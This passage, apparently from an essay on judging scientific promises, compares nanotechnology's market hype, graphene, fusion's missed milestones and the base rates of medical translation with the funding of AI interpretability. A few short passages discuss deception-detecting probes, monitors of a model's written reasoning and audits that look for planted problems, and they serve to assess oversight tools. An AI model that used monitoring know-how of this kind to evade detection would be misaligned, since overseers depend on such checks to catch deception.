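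The total came from adding up large parts of existing industries: about $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics, $180 billion for drugs, $100 billion for chemical plants and $70 billion for aerospace. The figure for drugs was based on the assumption that about half of drug production would come to depend on nanotechnology.

The $1 trillion market forecast came with a forecast of 2 million jobs. Roco had calculated the number of jobs by dividing $1 trillion by $500,000 of output per worker, so it was not additional evidence for the size of the market. Years later, the consulting firm Cientifica quoted the jobs figure as 200 million workers.

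Other firms published even higher forecasts, up to $2.95 trillion for 2015. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* explains how firms reached such figures. Cientifica acknowledged that it counted the full price of any product containing nanotechnology. If a $100 dose of a drug contained 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, the whole $100 went into the total. Lux Research did the same with cars, counting every Chevrolet Impala because one component contained nanoparticles.

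Counting only the 10 cents would be wrong too. Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers* quotes a vice president of Lux who argued that the economic benefit comes from how people use these materials, not from sales of them. The relevant figure is the difference the ingredient made. Suppose the drug would have sold for $70 without it. The ingredient then added $30, which is 300 times its cost but less than a third of the amount in the headline. Estimating this for thousands of products would be slow and uncertain, which is probably why the forecasters didn't try.

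Depending on what they included, analysts got totals that differed enormously.

| Source | What the total includes | Year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, in a review by the National Academies | Products based on old or new nanotechnology | 2004 | $158 billion |
| The same review | Products based on newer nanotechnology only | 2004 | Under $13 billion |
| Lux, in Assembly | Whole products using newer nanotechnology | 2014 (forecast) | $2.6 trillion |
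| The same forecast | Basic nanomaterials only | 2014 (forecast) | $13 billion |
| Lux, in a later count | Whole nano-enabled products | 2013 | Over $1 trillion |
| A market report from 2010 | Nanomaterials, tools and devices | 2015 (forecast) | $26 billion |

On the broad count, the trillion-dollar forecast came true two years early. Lab Manager's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available* gives totals of $339 billion for 2010, $731 billion for 2012 and more than $1 trillion for 2013. According to Bergeson (2014), in *NSF Announces Availability of Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology*, the NSF and the initiative's coordination office paid for the study. The NSF had also published the forecast, and the study used a similarly generous definition.

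Revenue counted this way can triple in three years without a comparable advance in the technology. It is enough for manufacturers to add one qualifying part to an expensive product that sells in the millions, such as a phone or a car.

Nanowerk (2010) reported the $26 billion forecast, less than 3% of the famous trillion-dollar forecast, and commented that it "feels a lot more honest". The National Nanotechnology Initiative now credits its work with adding at least $42 billion to the US economy in one year. These narrower figures don't show that the research was a waste of money, but a funder who had expected a new trillion-dollar industry would have been badly misled.

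### What people inside the field believed

Cynthia Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) traces the field's rhetoric while the word's meaning was still shifting, and finds that claims about the future helped to define what counted as nanotechnology. Visions of a distant future gave the field its appeal, and people then applied the word to nearer-term work so that they had something to deliver.

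For a companion study, *Time Matters*, Selin (2006) interviewed 17 people involved in nanotechnology. Some used the word for products already on sale and others for machines decades away, and Selin argues that these different time horizons worsened the confusion over its meaning. A director of the California Nanotechnology Initiative said that people in politics were more willing than scientists to say when results would arrive. The head of NASA's nanotechnology effort estimated that turning even existing knowledge into a viable product would take 10 or perhaps 15 years.

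Selin also met a start-up's chief executive who used a marketing theory to explain why other companies had failed. In this theory, new technologies fall into a "chasm" between early enthusiasts and ordinary customers. Managers can take comfort in this theory however badly a product sells, because poor sales may only mean that it hasn't reached ordinary customers yet.

Arie Rip, one of the two scholars behind the promise-requirement cycle, called beliefs of this kind folk theories. People base them on some experience and use them to decide what to do next, without checking them systematically. Rip analysed several that were common in the field in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), and Jones summarises three of them in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*. One was that the public greets every new technology with delight and then turns against it, as supposedly happened with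 genetically modified crops, though Rip thought this got the history of those crops wrong. Another was the hype cycle.

The third was that the public feared nanotechnology. Many insiders expected a film of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about a swarm of tiny robots, to cause a serious backlash, but surveys had found much less fear than they imagined. Rip called this fear of the public's fear "nanophobia-phobia". If he was right, part of the case for distancing the field from Drexler's ideas was based on a danger that supporters had exaggerated.

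### Graphene and the travelling promise

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Researchers in Manchester isolated it in 2004, and two of them won the Nobel Prize in Physics six years later. Graphene is extremely strong and conducts electricity very well, so people soon proposed using it in products from phones to aircraft.

Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016), in *Evolving Patterns of Anticipatory Governance*, followed these expectations through science, government and business. They examined how market forecasts, technology roadmaps, standards and the Nobel Prize shaped them. They concluded that the excitement moved from one setting to the next, and that a cycle plotted only against time does not show this movement.

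*The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) describes how the promise changed as different groups took it up. Scientists raised expectations in prominent papers and grant applications. Officials translated those expectations into economic growth and benefits to society, and created funding and protected opportunities. Companies and investors then translated them into the value of future markets. Each step can be reasonable even when the final claim goes well beyond the original experiment, so a funder who hears a market forecast should trace it back to the laboratory result behind it.

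Alvial-Palavicino regards the Graphene Flagship as a concrete result of this hype. According to TNW (2022), this European programme began in 2013 with a budget of €1 billion and the aim of bringing graphene into the mainstream within 10 years. Its director, Jari Kinaret, was more modest in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Graphene Has a Place on the Hype Cycle, Says European Flagship Director*, where he said 10 years was too short to get all the way. He also said he showed Gartner's curve in his presentations and thought graphene had probably passed the peak. His use of the curve is an example of one of Rip's folk theories.

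Graphene has since found uses in composites, coatings and films that spread heat, but few people would call it mainstream. Times Higher Education's *Graphene will ‘win another Nobel or two’, says Andre Geim* (2024) reports that Geim, one of the two prizewinners, considers it short-sighted to complain that graphene has failed to deliver. He may be right, because 20 years is not long for a new material.

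Companies also used the term "graphene" loosely, although it has a much clearer definition than "nanotechnology". Researchers in Singapore tested samples from 60 producers in 2018 and found that most companies were selling mainly small flakes of graphite, which a count of "graphene" sales would have included.

### What arrived, and whether the initiative caused it

Quantum dots are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on their size. They improve the colours of many televisions, and their discovery won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Alexei Ekimov found them in coloured glass in the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, Louis Brus found them in a liquid soon afterwards, and Moungi Bawendi's group published a good way to make them in 1993. The initiative began later, so it could not have caused this work, though it may have helped later researchers to improve the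 dots.

The lipid nanoparticles in the Covid-19 vaccines are a more important success. These tiny particles of fat protect fragile RNA and carry it into cells. They grew out of research on fatty bubbles that began in the 1960s, and regulators approved a cancer drug packaged in such bubbles in 1995. Pieter Cullis's group in Vancouver and companies connected with it later developed many of the key ingredients for carrying RNA. American researchers also contributed, some with nanotechnology grants. The initiative therefore deserves part of the credit, but it would be hard to argue that the vaccines depended on it.

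Computer chips are the largest example by value. Their smallest features shrank below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, which brought a huge existing industry within the initiative's size limit. Chipmakers had been making parts smaller for decades and had good reason to continue.

None of this shows how fast these technologies would have developed without the programme. One could estimate that by checking whether research groups that narrowly won its grants produced more useful work than groups that narrowly missed them. That comparison would be much better evidence of the programme's effect than a list of successful products.

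### Holding the definition fixed

A funder can guard against a changing label with a simple test:

1. Copy out the definition and examples that supporters used when they asked for the money, with the date.
2. List the successes that supporters now claim.
3. Keep only those that fit the original definition.
4. Remove any that already existed, then ask what the programme contributed to the rest.

How well nanotechnology kept its promise depends heavily on which promise counts as the original. No product meets Drexler's 1986 definition, but the initiative never adopted it, so it is fairer to judge the initiative by what Clinton said in 2000.

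By that standard, one of Clinton's three examples has more or less come true. Thanks mostly to the chip industry, the text of the Library of Congress's books would fit on a stack of memory cards the size of a sugar cube, though its films and recordings would not. Individual carbon nanotubes are far stronger than steel, but cables made from them keep little of that strength. Doctors still cannot routinely find tumours of a few cells. Thousands of products do, however, qualify as nanotechnology under the definition based on size alone.

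The test measures whether people delivered what they promised, not whether the money was well spent. The Covid-19 vaccines were a triumph whether or not we call them nanotechnology. A strict test can also penalise researchers for changing their goals as they learn, so it helps to score the new programme separately, by its own promises and from its own starting date.

The same question now arises for interpretability, as Google DeepMind's team and others move towards more practical work. A probe that catches deception fulfils the promise if the promise was to detect problems from a model's internal activity, but not if it was to understand the model's mechanisms almost completely. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning fulfils neither version, because it is a black-box method.

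Like quantum dots, probes predate the research that might get credit for them. Researchers were training probes years before anyone used SAEs on large language models, so a successful probe is weak evidence that money spent on SAEs paid off. A funder would want to know whether the probe relied on anything discovered through SAE research.

There is still a good case for the wider definition. Funders supported interpretability to make AI safer, so it would be foolish to reject an easy-to-run monitor because it reads text instead of activations. The same researchers may be well placed to check whether a model's written reasoning matches what happens inside it. The chemists who improved particles of fat did far more good than they would have by waiting for assemblers. A funder can support this work for the same reason, without changing their estimate of the odds of complete understanding.

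## Fusion: measurable progress and missed dates

Supporters and critics of nanotechnology could argue for years about whether it had arrived, because they meant different things by the word. Fusion researchers agree on their goal and have been able to calculate since the 1950s how close each experiment comes to it, but they have still missed one target date after another.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. Most researchers plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine to make helium and a fast neutron. A power plant would use the heat from this reaction to drive a turbine. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that 60 kilograms of fuel could in theory release as much energy as 250,000 tonnes of petrol, with no risk of a runaway reaction. But nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must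 be hotter than about 100 million degrees Celsius, and no solid container can hold anything that hot. Researchers either hold the fuel in a magnetic field, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, or crush a tiny fuel pellet with lasers so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

### The Lawson criterion and the triple product

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what conditions the hot fuel, or plasma, must reach. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain the modern version, which balances heating against losses. For each cubic metre of plasma with density *n* and temperature *T*:

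1. The new helium nuclei stay in the plasma and heat it at a rate of *n*²*h*, where *h* depends on temperature. They carry only a fifth of the fusion energy, and the neutrons escape with the rest.
2. The plasma radiates energy at a rate of *n*²*r*, where *r* also depends on temperature.
3. Heat leaks out. The plasma contains 3*nT* of energy and loses it over a typical time *τ*, the energy confinement time, so the leak is 3*nT*/*τ*.

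The plasma keeps itself hot if the heating at least equals the two losses, that is, if *nτ* ≥ 3*T*/(*h* − *r*). This is the Lawson criterion for ignition, the point at which the plasma no longer needs outside heating. Below about 50 million degrees, *r* is larger than *h*, so ignition is impossible at any density.

Multiplying *nτ* by the temperature gives the triple product, a single number that researchers use to compare experiments. They also report the scientific gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. A gain of 1 is breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical power plant would probably need a gain of at least 20 if it uses magnets, or 100 if it uses lasers.

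The triple product can mislead because higher temperature can't make up for low density or a short confinement time, though a longer confinement time can make up for low density. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton set the tokamak record in 1995 at around 500 million degrees. Two years later, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England achieved a higher gain, about 0.7, with a much lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu also caution that advocates of a design sometimes overstate its triple product by using the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time.

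*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) updates their figures, which show fast progress until 1984 and slower progress afterwards. In 1969 the Soviet T-3 tokamak reached a triple product of 2 × 10^16, in the units physicists use. By 1984 the American Alcator C had reached 1.2 × 10^20, so the record had doubled about every 14 months. It then took 11 years to rise less than sevenfold, to TFTR's 7.9 × 10^20, and no tokamak in the compilation has beaten that since. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should reach 7.4 × 10^21. If the trend from 1969 to 1984 had continued, a tokamak would have reached that figure by about 1991.

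Wurzel and Hsu note that people commonly blame the slowdown on cost, since each advance needed a far more expensive machine. The long plateau in the record occurred partly because nobody finished building the next machine, but research continued. In 2023, JET produced a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy in experiments meant to lengthen pulses and prepare for ITER rather than achieve a higher gain.

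### Bhabha's twenty years and the ZETA announcement

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha chaired the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos* quotes his prediction that within two decades somebody would find a way of "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". Time's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists thought the forecast highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted that it was conservative. When he was asked at the next conference how long the work would now take, he answered eighteen years, according to Modern Power Systems.

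According to the magazine, another prominent figure of the time said that new technologies normally took about twenty years to reach practical use. Bhabha may have relied on a similar rule of thumb. On a literal reading, he predicted only a controlled release of fusion energy, which TFTR and JET achieved on a large scale in the 1990s, producing more than 10 million watts for a few seconds at most. That was about twenty years later than he predicted, and fusion still does not supply electricity.

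In January 1958 British researchers announced that ZETA, a doughnut-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, had probably achieved fusion. They had detected neutrons, which fusion produces, and the laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90% certain that fusion was the source. The researchers withdrew the claim within months. The neutrons came from a small number of particles accelerated by instabilities in the plasma, rather than from fuel that was hot throughout. Wurzel and Hsu explain that such neutrons misled several early experiments and would not have scaled up to breakeven. In their compilation, ZETA's temperature is about 1 million degrees and its triple product is about 8 million times lower than ITER's target.

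The Harwell team had used neutrons as a proxy for heat, and the proxy failed because something other than heat could produce neutrons. In his history of fusion, *Sun in a Bottle*, the journalist Charles Seife argues that grand hopes push researchers into unjustified claims like Harwell's. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*, a review of the book, objects that Seife neglects the more important work of the wider community. Later progress gives this objection some support, since T-3 reached a triple product 22 times ZETA's within about a decade, and far larger gains followed.

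### The 1976 plan and the money that did not come

US officials later made a much more careful forecast. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976), a plan from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), gave different dates for a demonstration power plant depending on how much the government spent.

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
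|---|---|---|
| Steady research | Might never come | No total |
| Moderate expansion | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Moving faster would have saved money up to a point, because the government would have paid running costs for fewer years.

*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004), written by the chair of the committee that prepared the plan, reports that Congress passed a law in 1980 calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but the energy crisis was ending and the government never carried it out. The 1990 budget was $318 million. Consumer prices had doubled since 1978, so this was about $160 million in the plan's dollars, roughly what the programme had received in 1976. The plan's aggressive schedule called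 for $746 million in 1990.

A government panel then proposed a demonstration plant by 2025, assuming the budget would rise to $620 million by 1996. Congress instead cut the budget to $244 million, and later ordered the closure of TFTR and US withdrawal from ITER. The US has since rejoined ITER.

Supporters of fusion can fairly say that the 1976 dates were never tested. The planners had said in advance that the dates depended on funding, and warned that if funding stayed level, a practical system "might never be built". This is a much stronger defence than an excuse made up after a missed deadline, but it shows only that the forecast was not proved wrong. We can look at fusion projects that did get funded to judge whether the money would have been enough.

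TFTR had the mildest delay, producing its first plasma in December 1982 when planners had expected it to start in mid-1981. The US laser programme is a harder test because it received defence money and, in Dean's account, did considerably better than magnetic fusion. In 2004 Dean reported that its main facility aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010. Its researchers succeeded more than a decade after that target.

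The 1976 cost estimates also look too low. The planners allowed $800 million (about $4 billion today) to build an experimental reactor that would reliably produce more electricity than it used. ITER will not generate electricity, and by 2024 its estimated cost was over $22 billion, according to Gizmodo. The comparison is rough, since an international project has extra costs and the plan budgeted separately for research. Still, although the lack of money explains why there was no demonstration plant in 1998, $15.5 billion might not have been enough to build one.

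Forecasters also have to estimate whether a programme will get its funding. In *Reflections on Fusion's History*, Conn (1999) argues that outside events caused all of the field's major opportunities and downturns, and that scientific achievement alone never produced a lasting rise in support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has a 50% chance of meeting its date if it gets the money it wants and a 2% chance if it doesn't. If it has a 20% chance of getting the money, its overall chance is about 12%. Supporters who quote the 50% are being honest only if they also say that it assumes the programme gets the money.

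### ITER and the slippage rate

ITER grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Its partners, now China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States, want it to produce about 500 million watts of fusion power, ten times the power used to heat the plasma. Feore reports that they originally expected to pay €5.9 billion and start in 2016. By 2016 the construction estimate was about €20 billion. The 2024 schedule added €5 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. In October 2025, EU auditors put Europe's share alone at €25.8 billion.

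The slippage rate is the number of years added to a target date divided by the number of years between the old and new forecasts. For example, in 2016 ITER's managers scheduled first operation for 2025, and in 2024 they moved it to 2034. That added nine years to the target over eight years, a slippage rate of about 1.1.

| Schedule set in | First operation | Slippage rate since previous schedule | Start of deuterium-tritium fusion | Slippage rate since previous schedule |
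|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | – | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 0.75 | 2027 | – |
| 2016 | 2025 | 1.0 | 2035 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 1.1 | 2039 | 0.5 |

A rate of 0 means the target date hasn't moved. At 0.5, the date gets only six months closer each year, and at 1 it gets no closer. ITER's first operation was expected to be ten years away in both 2006 and 2024.

If the slippage rate *s* stayed constant and below 1, the true wait would be the announced wait divided by (1 − *s*). In 2024 the announced wait for deuterium-tritium fusion was 15 years. At the latest rate of 0.5, the true wait would be 30 years, until 2054. At the average rate from 2010 to 2024, about 0.86, it would be 105 years. The result depends too much on the period chosen to be useful as a forecast. The slippage rate is more useful as a reason to doubt an announced date and to ask what has changed since the last delay.

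Measuring delay also requires a milestone that stays the same. Günter (2024) warns in *The implications of the new ITER schedule* that the new schedule is not comparable with the original one. The "first plasma" planned for 2025 was to be a brief test of an unfinished machine. ITER (2024) expects to start in 2034 with a more complete machine, followed by 27 months of research. Pietro Barabaschi, the project's head, called the abandoned test "really rather symbolic" in Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. That may be true, but it was the milestone with the nearest date. The start of deuterium-tritium fusion still means the same thing, so its rate of 0.5 is a fairer measure of the recent delay.

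Official dates can also lag behind what insiders know. Gizmodo quotes Barabaschi as saying that ITER had made clear since October 2020 that the 2025 date was not achievable, yet the formal schedule did not change until 2024. A funder who compared only official schedules in 2023 would have found no slippage since 2016.

The news has since improved. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers have installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core, almost six months early, and expect to install the last in mid-2027. This is good evidence that the assembly schedule is realistic, but weaker evidence of how the finished machine will perform.

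### Ignition without a power plant

On December 5, 2022, researchers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. It was the first controlled experiment to pass breakeven, with a gain of about 1.5. But the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules of electricity from the grid. The fusion energy was about 1% of that, and NIF has no equipment to turn it into electricity.

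News reports that NIF had achieved ignition were correct. In 1997 a committee of the US National Academies had defined ignition for laser fusion as getting more fusion energy out than laser energy in. Under a definition based on what happens inside the fuel, NIF had already succeeded in August 2021, when fusion in the hot centre of a pellet set off a burn that spread outwards, although the fusion energy released was only about 0.7 times the laser energy. Neither definition counts the electricity used to run the laser.

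Efficiency shows most clearly how far NIF is from a power plant. NIF turned less than 1% of its electricity into laser light. If a plant converted 40% of its fusion energy back into electricity, it would need a gain of about 370 just to run such lasers. With lasers that were 10% efficient, it would need a gain of 25 to run them, and at a gain of 100 it could sell three-quarters of its electricity. NIF's designers had little reason to make the lasers efficient, because they built the facility mainly for nuclear weapons research. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, while NIF fires about once a day.

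In April 2025, NIF researchers reached a gain of 4.13, nearly three times the 2022 figure, but the energy released was only about 3% of the electricity used. As of September 2026, no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility consumed, according to *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026).

### The new private dates

Investors are still enthusiastic. The 56 companies in an industry survey raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion in total (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*). Less than $1 billion of the total came from public sources (SolarQuarter, 2026).

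Most of these companies have not chosen the designs with the best triple products. Wurzel and Hsu explain that the companies expect other designs to be cheaper and easier for the public to accept. This could be a wise choice, since the design with the best physics results may not produce the cheapest plant, but their plans depend on these other designs making advances that tokamaks have already made.

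Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded fusion company, has stayed with the tokamak and uses much stronger magnets to make it smaller. Its test machine, SPARC, was about 75% complete in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*. Wurzel and Hsu listed SPARC for 2025 in their first compilation and for 2027 in the update four years later, so the date slipped by about half a year for each year that passed.

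SPARC also has several standards of success. The company's Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, promises a gain above 1. Wurzel and Hsu give SPARC's stated mission as a gain of 2. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives a prediction of more than 10. A gain of 3 would meet the first two standards but fall well short of the third, so an investor should record now which standard the company's power plant plans depend on.

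The company says that plant, ARC, should supply the grid in the early 2030s. Its rival Helion promises electricity by 2028. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* reports that about 70% of the companies in the industry survey expect the first commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s. The European Commission is more cautious. Feore writes that its 2034 target is to have rules and finance in place so that companies can build commercial plants, not to generate electricity.

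Even if fusion plants produced electricity reliably, they might not be commercially viable. In *The Big Questions Facing Nuclear Fusion Energy*, McCrone (2026) asks whether fusion could ever compete with solar and wind power, and warns that overpromising could drive away the field's backers, which would make the expectation self-defeating. Researchers have now proposed an "economic Q" that accounts for construction costs and energy prices, according to nuclear-news' *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* (2026). Lawson's measure, which is about 70 years older, includes neither.

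### Interpretability has no triple product

Interpretability researchers have numbers that improve over time, such as the error an SAE leaves when it reconstructs a model's activations, but they have no equivalent of Lawson's calculation. Before anyone had made a good enough plasma, Lawson worked out from known physics how good it had to be. Nobody can yet calculate how small the reconstruction error must be for a tool to catch most deception, or show that any error would be small enough. Google DeepMind's team ran into this problem when its scores improved and it could not say how much the improvement mattered.

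Interpretability also differs from fusion in that the systems it studies keep changing. The conditions for fusing deuterium and tritium are the same as in 1955, but each new AI model may be harder to understand than the last. A tool could score better every year on a fixed model and still fall further behind what is needed to understand the newest ones.

The closest equivalent to fusion's gain is the share of planted problems that auditors find at a stated rate of false alarms. It measures something people want, but if auditors find 5 problems out of 20 this year, a funder still cannot tell how much more work it will take to find 15. Interpretability researchers could also repeat the ZETA mistake. A probe that seems to detect deception may be responding to something that merely accompanies it in the test examples, such as an unusual style of prompt, so researchers need to test it on examples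 where one is present without the other.

A funder should also ask for the total effort behind a result, just as a full account of NIF's energy use includes the electricity that runs its lasers. If a team reports that its tool found a hidden defect in an hour, the total includes the months of work and computing that went into building the tool for that model. A developer with a new model every few months would have to repeat much of that work each time.

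Slippage rates are easier to apply if people keep publishing dates for the same goal. If Anthropic announced in 2027 that it expected to detect most model problems by 2030, the date would have moved three years, from 2027 to 2030, in the two years since Amodei's essay, a rate of 1.5. The company's October 2026 goal has no slippage rate because the company retired it without setting a new date.

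## Signals that separate delivered promises from unfulfilled ones

Genomics, nanotechnology and fusion became famous partly because they promised so much, so they cannot show how often scientific promises come true. Estimating that base rate requires a study of promises chosen without regard to how they turned out. The best studies of this kind are in medicine.

### What became of 101 promising discoveries

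Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, identified 101 articles published in six major basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, researchers had tested 27 of the discoveries in at least one published randomised trial, and 19 of these had a favourable result in at least one. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only one of those widely.

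About 5% of the promises therefore led to a licensed treatment. With so few successes, the true rate for discoveries like these could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Discoveries dropped out at every stage. Only 27% reached a trial in patients, and 70% of those had a favourable one. Of the discoveries with a favourable trial, 74% still had no licence about 20 years after the original article. One in five licensed treatments came into wide use.

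Twenty years may be too short a wait, since the cystic fibrosis gene would have counted as a failure under these rules until 2012. But more time probably wouldn't have helped many of the 101, because discoveries without a published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later. Discoveries moved to human testing about eight times as fast when an author of the article worked for a company. Companies may have sped up the work or joined projects that already looked likely to succeed.

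A newer study found a similar approval rate, although many more treatments reached trials. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews of treatments tested in animals. Among the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old, 50% reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval. The approval rate was 1% for heart and circulatory diseases and 20% for cancer, though the cancer figure comes from only 15 treatments.

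The rate also depends on what counts as success. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, followed treatments that researchers had tried on acute injuries in rats, mice and other small animals. Of the 83 drugs that had gone on to human trials and whose outcome they could judge, only 3 (3.6%) won approval as the first drug of their kind for the injury tested in animals. Four more were approved for that injury with some qualification, and 29 were approved for a different condition. Counting all 36 as successes raises the rate to 43%.

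### How long the successes took

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues measured delays in a 2008 follow-up, which Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes at length. They took treatments that were each backed by a study with at least 1,000 citations, and traced each one back to the first publication or patent describing the substance. The median delay from that first description to the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the delays ran from 14 to 44 years.

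Among these treatments, the median delay was 44 years for those whose benefits later studies contradicted or found to be exaggerated, and about 17 years for the rest. The first group included substances such as vitamin E, which people had taken for decades before anyone claimed that it greatly improved survival. The 17-year figure is the better guide to how long real advances took, though individual cases ranged from 4 to 50 years.

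These delays cover only treatments that succeeded. Discoveries that led nowhere are left out, so a median of 17 years is no reason to expect success in year 17. The length of a delay also depends on where the count starts. Ineichen and colleagues found a median of 10 years from first animal study to approval, but an animal study may come long after a substance is first described. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of such delays and found few that could be compared, because researchers had measured different things between different points.

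### How accurate technology forecasts have been

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked old forecasts about many kinds of technology. It counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 about 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did, even though the rule allowed them a larger error in years.

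Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so fusion's long run of delays is not typical. But an event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast, so forecasters may have been more optimistic than this suggests.

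Researchers can check only some old forecasts. New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related report for the US Defense Department, whose analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence for the funder then called Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), was not convinced by the models of random guessing that Fye and colleagues used. He concluded that old long-range forecasts teach us little. Many are too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988. Few came with probabilities, and it is hard to know which were obvious at the time.

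*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a much better result, but used an easier test. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 predictions about military technology in 2020, taken from five sources, one of them a novel. The average accuracy was 76%. A technology passed if a tested version existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had arrived. For example, if someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, the prediction would count as a success. Under the 30% rule, it would fail because the weapon arrived about eight years too soon.

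Some of the 81 predictions were also easy. One, published in 2000, was that a mortar round would be precision-guided, but the Swedish army had received guided mortar rounds in the 1990s. Kott and Perconti also did not count the technologies their forecasters failed to predict.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, studied 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Only four had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015. Eight technologies that the magazine had not listed, including smartphones and cloud computing, had also passed that mark. Sales are a crude measure, though, and 2015 was too early to judge some of the choices. Natural language processing, from the 2001 list, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion, but has since led to ChatGPT and Claude.

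Forecasts about computing have done better than others in several studies. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time, compared with about 80% of those in computers and communication. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were 87% accurate for information technologies and 65% accurate for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright attributes the better record in computing to the fact that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Interpretability researchers also work with computers, but this record is only a weak reason for optimism about their field, because cheaper chips do not guarantee that they will understand a model.

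### Promises that came true on time

Signals drawn only from disappointments might be common to all research, so they need to be compared with successes such as Covid-19 vaccines. In March 2020 the US official Anthony Fauci expected a vaccine to take a year to a year and a half. British and US regulators authorised their first ones that December. The US regulator had said in June that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective, and the first two RNA vaccines were about 95% effective in their trials. Part of the technology was already in use in a drug, approved in 2018, that carried RNA in particles of fat.

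The Apollo programme also met its deadline. In 1961 John F. Kennedy asked Americans to land a person on the moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did so in July 1969. The goal never changed, and it was clear that the astronauts had reached it. But landings remained very expensive, and NASA ended them in 1972.

AI itself has progressed faster than many people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts that 169 subject experts and skilled general forecasters made in 2022. Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that participants underestimated AI progress, including language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge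 and reading.

### Seven signals

Comparing these successes with the records of genomics, nanotechnology and fusion suggests seven signals. Each field had several promises, and some did better than others, so the table often has more than one answer for a field.

| Signal | Genomics | Nanotechnology | Fusion | When people could see it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost per useful result | Yes for sequences, much less for medical advice | Yes for computer chips, a trend that began earlier | No, each advance needed a more expensive machine | After several years of cost records | Systematic |
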